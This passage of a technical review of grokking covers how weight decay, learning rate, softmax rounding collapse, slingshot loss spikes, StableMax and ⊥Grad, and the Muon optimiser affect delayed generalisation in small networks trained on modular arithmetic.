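| 1.43 | 0.00125 | 560 | Reached 94.8% training accuracy, then fell to 20.4% |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 | Never fitted the training data |

### What decay does to features in the spectral theory

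The previous section derived the delay by assuming that the gradient vanishes after memorisation. In the spectral theory, the gradient remains nonzero because weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly.

The theory describes the network's features using its neural tangent kernel, a matrix that shows how strongly small weight changes can alter the outputs. Each eigenvector is a pattern across all the outputs, and its eigenvalue Λ measures how easily training can change the outputs in that pattern. For modular addition, the patterns needed to generalise are waves like those in the rotation mechanism.

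Suppose first that the features stay fixed. Pracher and colleagues prove that training with a squared loss and an L2 penalty then leaves a fixed fraction of each pattern unlearned:

$$\text{unlearned fraction} = \frac{D\tilde\lambda}{\Lambda + D\tilde\lambda}$$

$\tilde\lambda$ is the weight decay relative to the scale of the loss, and D describes how the output grows with the weights. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so D = 2. With $\tilde\lambda$ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 is 2% short of its target, and one with Λ = 0.02 is 50% short. The answers can still be correct, since accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

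This leftover error produces a gradient that changes the features. If correcting the error also makes the pattern easier to learn, Λ grows, while decay pulls it down:

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\tilde\lambda\left(\frac{a y}{\Lambda + 2\tilde\lambda} - \Lambda\right)$$

where y is the amount of the pattern in the correct answers and a measures how strongly the error changes Λ. The first term in the brackets is growth and the second is decay. Because the factor $\tilde\lambda$ multiplies both, the number of steps needed is again proportional to 1/(ηλ). Decay thus sets the speed of the change even though the gradient builds the features. Held-out accuracy can still jump, because it changes only when the correct answer overtakes its rivals, and many examples may reach that point at nearly the same Λ.

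The equation describes a single pattern and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. Neither assumption follows from the architecture. But Pracher and colleagues observed the expected growth in a network trained on addition modulo 97. Wave patterns in its kernel became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off.

### Where strong decay and high learning rates fail

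The growth of Λ stops when the two terms balance, at

$$\Lambda_* = -\tilde\lambda + \sqrt{\tilde\lambda^2 + ay}$$

Stronger decay lowers the value at which Λ settles. With ay = 1, this value is 0.90 at $\tilde\lambda$ = 0.1 but only 0.41 at $\tilde\lambda$ = 1. If the network needs a larger Λ to generalise, it never will, however long it trains. Raising η doesn't help, because it only changes how quickly Λ approaches this value. When λ is just low enough for the network to generalise, Λ grows very slowly near the end, so the boundary bends away from η = A/λ towards higher learning rates. At still higher λ, the network fails to learn even the training data, because the error in the patterns it had already learned becomes too large.

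For the fully connected networks, Pracher and colleagues put the limit for generalising at λ = 0.0007 and the limit for fitting at about 0.00084. They estimated both limits from the map itself, so the agreement between theory and map is weaker evidence than it may appear. The limit for generalising is also the upper end of the range they used for the fit. The fitted values imply that Λ grows by only 0.03% between memorising and generalising, and matching the observed times requires a separate correction factor of 25. Pracher and colleagues accept that the fit tests the shape of the boundary and not the amount of feature growth. The theory matches even the shape only roughly, since at low λ the measured boundary has a slope of −1.17 on a logarithmic plot, compared with −0.90 for the full theory and −1 for the simple inverse law.

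A high learning rate fails because the steps overshoot. With fixed features, each SGD step multiplies the remaining error in a pattern by roughly 1 − hΛ, where h is η times the scale of the loss. If hΛ = 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the error changes sign but halves. If hΛ = 2.5, the factor is −1.5 and the error grows at every step. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\mathcal N\Lambda_{\max} + 2\lambda}$$

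where $\mathcal N$ is the scale of the loss. For the fully connected networks the fitted limit is about 18.9 at low decay, which is below the learning rate of the last run in the table. This is only a local estimate, since the eigenvalues change as the features do.

### Decay sweeps under AdamW

Grids this fine are lacking for AdamW, but some experiments vary λ at a fixed learning rate, which gives a single line across the map. The largest, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), kept η at 0.001 and trained on half of the addition table modulo 97. It trained its main model, a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million parameters, 210 times over 13 values of λ, with 10 to 30 seeds per value. Below about λ = 0.016, almost no network grokked. From λ = 0.1 to 2, nearly all did, and the time to grok fell by a factor of 13, from 1,090 to 83 epochs. At λ = 10, all attention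 heads became identical and the networks failed.

Verma treats the lower threshold as a critical point. As in the SGD maps, it may largely reflect the length of the runs. In a second experiment, Verma trained networks on four modular operations for 10,000 epochs, with five seeds for each combination of operation, size and λ. A fully connected network also trained for 10,000 epochs, on addition only, with ten seeds per value. Assuming that an epoch is one pass through the training data, or about ten steps, these runs lasted about 100,000 steps. The table compares their length with the decay timescale at the threshold:

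| Network | Optimiser | ηλ at the threshold | Run length in decay timescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pracher and colleagues, transformer | SGD | 0.000017 | 1.0 |
| Pracher and colleagues, fully connected | SGD | 0.00011 | 2.6 |
| Verma, transformer, 0.82 million parameters | AdamW | 0.0000077 | 0.8 |
| Verma, transformer, 19 million parameters | AdamW | 0.000013 | 1.3 |
| Verma, fully connected | AdamW | 0.000051 | 5.1 |

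In all three transformer experiments, the run lasts about one decay timescale at the threshold λ, although η differs by orders of magnitude between the two optimisers. The fully connected networks needed longer runs relative to the decay timescale with both optimisers. If run length explains these thresholds, the λ below which a network "does not grok" depends partly on how long the experimenter chose to train it.

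The upper limit varies much more. With λ = 1 and ten seeds at each size, Verma's 0.82-million-parameter model grokked reliably, but an 85-million-parameter model had collapsed by epoch 3,000, with all its heads identical. Both models used η = 0.001, so it is unclear whether the larger one needed weaker decay or a lower learning rate.

A much smaller model also failed at λ = 1. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on 80 of the 100 pairs in addition modulo 10, using AdamW with η = 0.003. The share of runs that reached 70% held-out accuracy was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1. Ootani reports ten seeds per value, but ten runs cannot give 27%. That figure matches the 81 successes in 300 runs that the paper reports elsewhere for λ = 0.01.

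Run length could also explain this rise. Training lasted at most 7,500 steps, which is about two decay timescales at λ = 0.1 but only a fifth of one at λ = 0.01. However, a fifth of the networks generalised without any weight decay, and held-out accuracy lagged behind training accuracy only briefly. The experiment is therefore a better measure of whether a network generalises than of how long generalisation is delayed.

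Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which only affects rounding, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. The number of successes was similar in the two cases, at 74 and 81. In maps with one seed per cell, individual cells near a boundary are therefore unreliable, although a line fitted through many cells is less affected.

### What belongs to SGD and what to AdamW

Under plain SGD, the absolute position of every boundary depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the gradients ten times as large, so keeping the same balance between gradient and decay requires ten times the λ, and the largest stable η falls almost tenfold. AdamW divides out the scale of the gradients, so its maps should barely change. Values of λ therefore can't be compared directly between SGD and AdamW maps.

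Strong decay also limits weights differently under SGD and AdamW. Under SGD, it limits a weight's size to g/λ, where g is the size of the weight's gradient. Under AdamW, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves by about η per step while decay removes ηλ|θ|, so the two balance at |θ| = 1/λ, whatever the size of the gradient. At λ = 10, a weight can hardly stay above 0.1. Most weights settle well below this bound because their gradients fluctuate.

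The inverse law η = A/λ has good support only for SGD. For AdamW, there is evidence that the delay is inversely proportional to λ over a limited range. In a further test on Nanda and colleagues' transformer, Liu and colleagues found that very strong decay disrupted training and that networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than this relation predicts. Truong and colleagues' AdamW runs slowed down far more at low η than an inverse law predicts. The boundary between memorising and grokking may therefore be a different curve under AdamW.

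### Lazy and rich learning

Another explanation of the delay is based on how much the network's features change. In lazy learning, the features stay almost fixed and the network fits the data by recombining them. In rich learning, the features adapt to the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network first memorises lazily and generalises once it has moved to rich learning. Pracher and colleagues report that they could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, image classification and modular addition by changing how lazy the learning was. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a class of networks with weight decay first favours a solution like that of a fixed-feature model and later a different one.

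Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness through the readout scale α, a constant that multiplies the network's output. With a large α, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. A larger α also increases the gradient, by a factor of about α² under squared loss, so they divided the learning rate by α² to keep SGD's steps the same size.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, showed that this correction, dividing η by α², fails under AdamW. AdamW already cancels most of the effect of α on the size of the gradient, so the correction makes the steps smaller. It also weakens the decay, which is multiplied by η. With α = 2, η falls to a quarter and the decay timescale becomes four times as long, so grokking would slow down even if laziness had no effect.

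Singh and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using AdamW and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With the correction, a larger α delayed generalisation. When they kept η at 0.001 instead, a larger α made the network generalise sooner. They attribute this to the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that become more extreme as α grows.

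Singh and colleagues also measured the effective number of dimensions occupied by the features just before the output layer, using only training examples. This number changed continuously throughout training, including before generalisation. They conclude that these transformers learn richly from the start, rather than switching regimes.

They also found that generalisation depends on architectural choices the map doesn't include. Without changing η or λ, they added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard size, at different points in the network. Normalising the inputs of the MLP gave the fastest generalisation over five seeds. When they normalised only the inputs that determine the attention weights, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

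The objection to the readout scale is convincing for AdamW, but it does not affect experiments with SGD and squared loss, for which the correction was designed, or the proof by Lyu and colleagues. The continuous change in the features is weaker evidence against an early lazy phase, because features can change while the network still fits the training data mainly with its initial features. The spectral theory combines the two views by assuming that features stay nearly fixed during the initial fit and change steadily afterwards.

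The timing of grokking cannot show which account is correct. Pracher and colleagues point out that Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in *To Grok Grokking* (2026) that delayed generalisation also occurs in ridge regression, a linear model whose features never change. A related analysis of linear models gives the same 1/(ηλ) timescale. A boundary of the form η = A/λ is therefore compatible with either account.

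Pracher and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing the features while keeping η and λ fixed. They trained 40 pairs of fully connected networks on addition modulo 97 with SGD. Both networks in a pair had the same initial weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps one received an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of a trained network. Both then continued with the ordinary loss. The networks that received the penalty reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This is good evidence that feature learning accounts for part of the delay in these networks. The penalty changed many patterns at once, so the test does not isolate the growth of a single pattern.

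## Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues trained a network on modular division for a million steps using Adam without weight decay, and it still generalised. In most of the explanations so far, weight decay drives the change that follows memorisation.

### The slingshot cycle

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, repeated that experiment and examined what happens during the delay. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo 97, using Adam with η = 0.001, λ = 0 and batches of 512. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but held-out accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the network went through a repeating cycle:

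1. The norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly. The training loss stays close to zero, and the features that feed into this layer barely change.
2. The training loss suddenly spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
3. The norm levels off and the features change quickly.

Thilak and colleagues called this cycle a slingshot. Held-out accuracy tended to jump near the spikes, and without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost exclusively in runs with slingshots. Slingshots and grokking both appeared on all 18 arithmetic datasets they tried. Slingshots occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, a related optimiser that also divides each gradient by its recent size, but not with SGD. A transformer trained with SGD and momentum for 1.5 million steps, at three learning rates, had no slingshots and did not generalise.

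Thilak and colleagues suspected the constant ε in Adam's denominator, which is usually $10^{-8}$. For a steady gradient g, Adam's update has size

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

If the gradient g is much larger in size than ε, Adam's update is about the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient is much smaller than ε, the update is about η|g|/ε, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is 100,000 at the usual values.

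At such a high rate, the steps overshoot, as they can under SGD, unless the curvature of the loss surface stays below 2ε/η, which is 0.00002 at the usual values. Raising ε to $10^{-5}$ raises this limit to 0.02. Thilak and colleagues therefore proposed that the spikes occur when the loss surface becomes too curved, and they measured a brief peak in curvature at each spike.

They tested this by varying ε. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At ε = $10^{-5}$ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. This fits the proposal, but ε also affects the size of updates between slingshots. With a gradient of $10^{-9}$, the update is about $9 \times 10^{-5}$ at ε = $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ at ε = $10^{-5}$. A network with a large ε might therefore fail to generalise because it has almost stopped learning, even if generalising doesn't require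 slingshots.

### How rounding stops learning

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) later traced the problem to how computers calculate the loss. They showed that without weight decay, the logits can grow until the softmax fails numerically.

The softmax gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding anything less than half of that gap to 1 leaves it unchanged. Take an example from Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, with a logit of 9 for the correct answer and −9 for each of two wrong ones:

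1. The software subtracts the largest logit from all three to avoid overflow, which gives 0, −18 and −18.
2. The exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015. Their sum is 1.00000003, which the computer rounds to exactly 1.
3. The correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0.
4. The gradient for each logit is its probability minus its target. For the correct answer this is 1 − 1 = 0, when it should be −0.00000003. The wrong answers keep their gradients of 0.000000015, because floating-point numbers are much more precise near 0 than near 1.

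With logits of 8 and −8, the sum would be about 1.0000002 and the gradient would survive. Barron and colleagues measure confidence by the margin

$$m = z_t - \ln\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct answer. The gradient for that answer vanishes above a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit and 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. According to *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), virtually all standard machine-learning libraries have this fault.

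Prieto and colleagues call the failure softmax collapse. They measured it in fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on addition modulo 113 with AdamW and λ = 0. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened later with a 64-bit softmax and earlier with a 16-bit one. When the networks trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse began before test accuracy had improved at all. Artificially removing the correct answer's gradient in a network that was still generalising also stopped progress.

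The amount of training data can therefore help explain why only some networks grok without weight decay. A smaller training set is easier to memorise, so its margins reach the limit sooner. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the same table and saw no grokking without regularisation.

The logits keep growing because, once every training answer is correct, scaling them all up lowers the loss without changing any answer. A network can do this by enlarging its weights. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, making every weight 1% larger raises the logits by about 3%. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates lined up closely with the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

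### From a rounding error to a spike

Prieto and colleagues left open whether collapse also causes slingshots. In *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues found that it does. When they calculated the loss in 64-bit arithmetic but kept the weights in 32-bit, the spikes disappeared.

With exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero. Collapse removes the only negative gradient, the one for the correct answer, so in the example above the rest sum to 0.00000003. This small excess pushes the output layer's average weight vector away from the average feature vector, and then pushes the features away from the weights. The two effects reinforce each other and can grow exponentially. Eventually the margins of some examples fall below the limit, and the gradients for their correct answers suddenly return. Subtracting the mean from the logit gradients restores the zero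 sum, and this also eliminated the spikes.

Adam turns the returning gradient into a large step because its denominator has shrunk in the meantime. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimate the size of this step for a single weight with η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Suppose its gradient has been steady at $3\times10^{-9}$ and jumps to $1.19\times10^{-7}$:

$$m_t = 0.9\,(3\times10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19\times10^{-7}) \approx 1.5\times10^{-8}$$

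$$\sqrt{v_t} = \sqrt{0.95\,(3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-8}$$

With ε = $10^{-8}$, the step is about 0.0004. At a real spike, many updates in the output layer clustered near ±0.0004, compared with a typical size of 0.00001 beforehand. These simultaneous changes made the network's predictions almost random. The estimate fits the updates at the spike better than those before it. For the steady gradient, the same formula gives 0.0002, over twenty times the observed value.

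The calculation also shows why a larger ε suppresses spikes. The table repeats it for three values of ε, keeping the gradients the same, alongside what Liu, Cao and colleagues observed:

| Adam's ε | Calculated step when the gradient returns | Observed spikes |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0004 | Repeated |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000014 | Less frequent |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0000015 | None |

A single spike does not require an adaptive optimiser. When Liu, Cao and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with η = 100,000 just after the loss reached zero, the spike came at about the same time as with Adam. The network then diverged permanently, whereas Adam recovers because the large gradients increase its denominator again. SGD at ordinary learning rates probably avoids slingshots because its steps are too small to cause them.

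Under Adam, lower learning rates made slingshots more likely in a sweep from 0.00001 to 0.01. Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep the network away from sharp minima. This conflicts somewhat with their argument that the curvature of the loss vanishes late in training and so cannot cause the spikes.

### Preventing collapse without decay

If collapse is what stops these networks from generalising, preventing it should make decay unnecessary. Prieto and colleagues tested this with StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

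$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0\end{cases}$$

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer's probability is 10/10.2, or 98%, so the gradient is still substantial.

With StableMax and no weight decay, the fully connected network grokked on three standard tasks. One was modular addition trained on 40% of the table, where test accuracy had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, so generalisation doesn't require a falling norm. The output weights for modular addition were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. This suggests that the two networks use a similar mechanism, although Prieto and colleagues didn't analyse theirs in detail.

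StableMax made generalisation possible but left it delayed. To remove the delay, Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), which discards the part of the gradient that would merely enlarge or shrink the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta^\top \nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta$$

A transformer trained with the SGD version and no weight decay reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. On modular addition, a fully connected network trained with the AdamW version reached 100% training and test accuracy at almost the same time. It generalised sooner than the same network trained with the best weight decay found in a sweep. A weight decay of λ = 8 prevented full generalisation.

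With the SGD version, each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem their norm can only grow:

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert\nabla_\perp L\rVert^2$$

If the steps are small, ⊥Grad keeps the weight norm close to its initial value. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark similarly held the norm at a small value and nearly eliminated grokking. ⊥Grad's success is therefore compatible with a critical norm, provided the network starts near it. The StableMax runs are stronger evidence that the norm need not fall, but StableMax also changes how large the logits must be for a given loss, so it may change the best norm too.

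Neither method clearly improves ordinary training. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Prieto and colleagues measured 69.3% accuracy with the standard method, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with ⊥Grad, over three seeds. When they trained GPT-2 small, a language model, on Wikipedia text, the correct token was among the top five predictions 60.5%, 51.9% and 59.6% of the time, respectively. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) notes, however, that the developers of two reasoning models, HRM and TRM, trained them with StableMax for stability.

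### Do spikes cause generalisation?

The timing of the spikes suggests that they might contribute to generalisation. When Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a network on modular division, test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that clipping the gradient to a maximum norm shrank the spikes and slowed generalisation, but did not prevent it.

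However, clipping can also reduce useful updates, and raising ε shrinks every step taken with a small gradient. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε could stop learning even before collapse. They suggest that SGD might also fail to generalise because its updates after memorisation can become too small to change a 32-bit weight. The SGD runs without slingshots are therefore weak evidence that spikes are needed.

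Networks can grok without slingshots. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers did when trained with weight decay, although reducing the precision of the loss was enough to induce slingshots in a one-layer model. Thilak and colleagues achieved grokking without instability on a division task by normalising the last layer's weights and inputs, which stops the logits from growing without limit.

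Barron and colleagues isolated the effect of the spikes more cleanly, by correcting the rounding error without changing the loss function. They calculate the correct answer's gradient as

$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

which is mathematically the same as the probability minus 1 but avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. For the example above, it gives the correct −0.00000003. This eliminated the slingshots in their experiments.

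One-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1 grokked faster with the corrected gradient on all five seeds. Mean test accuracy was 100% with the corrected gradient and 94% with the standard one. In two-layer networks trained on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, also with five seeds, test accuracy was the same with both gradients until it reached 61% at about step 1,250. A spike then reduced it to 23% with the standard gradient, while it rose to 85% with the corrected one.

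The spikes were harmful in both cases, but Barron and colleagues suggest that they may help in networks like those of Thilak and colleagues, which normalise the features just before the output layer. Scaling up the weights that feed into this normalisation leaves the logits unchanged, but a step of a given size then changes the weights' direction less. A spike that enlarges these weights would therefore act like a cut in the learning rate. Barron and colleagues did not test this on the original division task.

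The spikes are most likely a by-product of rounding errors. They may still trigger generalisation in a particular run, because a large step can restart learning that collapse has stalled. With an exact gradient, learning would not stall in this way, so no spike would be needed to restart it.

### Simpler solutions or smaller logits?

Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly helps by limiting the logits. At first, enlarging the weights reduces the training loss by more than it increases the decay penalty. Once these balance, the network can improve further only by changing the direction of its weights, and it begins to generalise. ⊥Grad prevents this initial growth, which would explain why it removes the delay before generalisation. But it also prevents the effective learning rate from falling as the weights grow, and Prieto and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

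Decay does not always keep the logits small enough to avoid collapse. Barron and colleagues derived where the margin settles under AdamW by setting the update to zero:

$$\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta = 0$$

When the gradient is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so the margin stops growing at roughly

$$m \approx \ln(1/\epsilon)$$

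At ε = $10^{-8}$ this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. Changing λ has little effect, since it enters only through a logarithm. Barron and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1 and three to five seeds per setting:

| Adam's ε | Predicted margin | Margin with corrected gradient | Test accuracy, corrected | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, StableMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
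| $10^{-8}$ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| $10^{-16}$ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% | 96.5% | 97.3% |

The standard calculation can therefore collapse at the usual ε even with strong decay. These networks still mostly generalised, probably because decay keeps bringing some margins back below the limit, which restores their gradients.

Decay also seems to help when rounding is not a problem. With the corrected gradient, Barron and colleagues' networks for $a^2+b^2$ reached 85% test accuracy without decay and 100% with λ = 0.2, although ε differed between these experiments. Squared loss also avoids collapse, since it involves no softmax and penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. Networks with one hidden layer can grok under squared loss without decay, but Prieto and colleagues found that deeper ones did not generalise in the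 same setting.

Avoiding collapse also would not explain why the delay kept shrinking in proportion to 1/λ in Schiffman's experiments. The balance that Prieto and colleagues describe might explain it, because a network reaches that balance sooner under stronger decay. Their account also overlaps with circuit efficiency, since a network that can no longer enlarge its weights can still reduce the loss by shifting to a more efficient mechanism. The StableMax results show that such a mechanism can form without weight decay, but decay can still affect how soon it forms and how many frequencies it uses.

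Collapse also occurs in language models, with different consequences. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter GPT model without weight decay and found a loss of exactly zero on about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step, mostly in highly predictable phrases such as "example.org". The logits grew more when the loss was calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, reaching a mean of 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in 32-bit. They attribute the growth to the uneven frequency of words, which pushes the features and output weights in a common direction even without rounding errors. In this model, rounding errors partly counteracted that push.

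## Replacing AdamW with Muon in modular arithmetic

AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. Developers now use Muon to train large language models. Several groups have tested whether Muon makes small transformers grok sooner.

### How the Muon update works

A weight matrix W turns the inputs of a layer into its outputs. At each training step, Muon updates W as follows:

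1. It adds the new gradient matrix $G_t$ to a decaying sum of earlier ones, $B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t$, where μ is typically 0.95.
2. The singular value decomposition, $B_t = U\Sigma V^\top$, describes this momentum matrix as a set of independent directions. Each direction links a pattern in the inputs (a column of V) to a pattern in the outputs (a column of U). Its singular value, on the diagonal of Σ, measures its strength.
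3. Muon replaces every singular value with a number close to 1, which leaves $O_t \approx UV^\top$. This is called orthogonalisation.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and a scale factor γ, and applies weight decay:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\gamma\, O_t, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\max(1,\, n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}})}$$

The scale factor γ changes the step size only for matrices with more outputs than inputs. A matrix that turns 128 inputs into 512 outputs has γ = 2, so its steps are twice as large.

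Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates step 3 with Newton–Schulz iterations. It first divides $B_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It then repeatedly applies a polynomial that leaves U and V alone but changes each singular value s to

$$3.4445\,s - 4.775\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

These coefficients are the defaults in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Take a diagonal momentum matrix with entries 10 and 1, which are also its singular values. Ordinary momentum would move the weights ten times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon's iterations change the two values as follows:

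| Newton–Schulz iterations | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (after division) | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

After one iteration, the first direction is still twice as strong as the second. After the usual five, the two are almost equal, though the values never settle at exactly 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) points out that the approximation fails for very weak directions. A direction that starts 10,000 times weaker than the strongest reaches only about 0.05.

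Adam would also equalise this diagonal matrix, because each direction corresponds to a single weight. The two optimisers differ when directions are spread over several weights. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

also has singular values of 10 and 1. If the gradient is steady, Adam moves all four weights by about η. That update is a matrix of equal entries, which has no component at all in the weaker direction. Exact orthogonalisation gives the identity matrix, which moves both directions equally.

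Muon normally trains only the hidden-layer matrices, and AdamW trains the rest. In the one-layer transformer of *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Muon trained 87% of the 226,048 parameters. AdamW trained the embeddings and the readout, the final matrix that turns features into logits.

### The first comparison

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, were the first to report that Muon speeds up grokking. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and the parity of 10-bit strings. They mention seven tasks in the abstract but list only six datasets. They tested each task with three versions of softmax, including StableMax. Held-out accuracy first reached 95% after an average of 153.09 epochs with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon, about a third fewer.

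This result is hard to interpret because Tveit and colleagues do not report the learning rates or the number of seeds, and they average over all tasks and softmax versions. They also used 50–80% of each table for training. With so much data, networks tend to generalise soon after they fit the training set, so the comparison may largely measure general learning speed. The reported p-value of $6.33\times10^{-8}$ is also too small for the t-statistic of 5.02, although the difference would be significant either way if the runs were independent.

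### Which part of Muon makes the difference?

Tveit and colleagues attributed the speed-up to both orthogonalisation and control of the update's scale. Wang tested these separately by turning each one on or off for the hidden matrices of a one-layer transformer. The task was addition modulo 97 with 40% of the table for training, η = 0.001 and five seeds per version:

| Version | First-crossing time (steps) | Stable time (steps) |
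|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scale factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalisation alone was 26% faster than AdamW, and adding the scale factor made no significant difference. Wang concluded that orthogonalisation is the active ingredient.

The comparison between the first two rows is sound, but the third row is weaker evidence. Without orthogonalisation, update size depends on gradient size, as in SGD, so this version may need a very different learning rate. In Wang's sweep, this version took 3,319 steps at η = 0.001 but 938 at η = 0.003, where full Muon took 881.

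*Post-Grokking Collapse* also removed orthogonalisation, on addition modulo 113, and the network then needed a learning rate of 0.3 or 1 to learn. At 0.3 it grokked at step 3,100, sooner than the 5,400 steps of the paper's selected Muon setting. All six runs without orthogonalisation later ended in numerical failure. Orthogonalisation therefore seems to help at ordinary learning rates, but it may not be the only way to get the speed-up.

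The benefit also depends on the task. Wang repeated the comparison on two other operations, again with five seeds, and measured the first-crossing time:

| Version | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,850 | 2,250 |
| Full Muon | 8,925 (4 of 5 seeds) | 1,850 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 6,230 | 1,710 |
| Orthogonalisation only, one iteration | 5,040 | 1,390 |

On subtraction, full Muon was clearly slower than AdamW. Wang attributes this to the scale factor, because removing it saved about 2,700 steps. But the version with five iterations and no scale factor still did not beat AdamW, so the scale factor cannot be the whole explanation. On addition, the scale factor had no clear effect.

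### Fast crossings and stable solutions

Wang found that more accurate orthogonalisation did not consistently speed up grokking. On addition with the scale factor on, accuracy first crossed 95% at step 1,544 with one orthogonalisation iteration, 2,000 with three and 1,856 with five. With one iteration, however, accuracy did not stay above 95% until step 3,136, whereas the other two versions were stable from the first crossing. In an eight-seed comparison, the one-iteration version without the scale factor collapsed on six seeds, to accuracies as low as 23–38%.

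Wang suggests that a rough approximation lets the weights drift away from the solution, and that larger steps make the drift worse. The learning-rate sweep, with four seeds per cell, fits this idea. Each cell gives the first-crossing time followed by the stable time:

| Version | η = 0.0003 | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,750 / 7,633 (3 of 4 seeds crossed) | 2,381 / 6,044 | 838 / 7,769 |
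| Full Muon | 5,481 / 5,481 | 1,856 / 4,744 | 881 / 6,631 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 5,925 / 5,925 | 1,738 / 4,550 | 731 / 7,019 |
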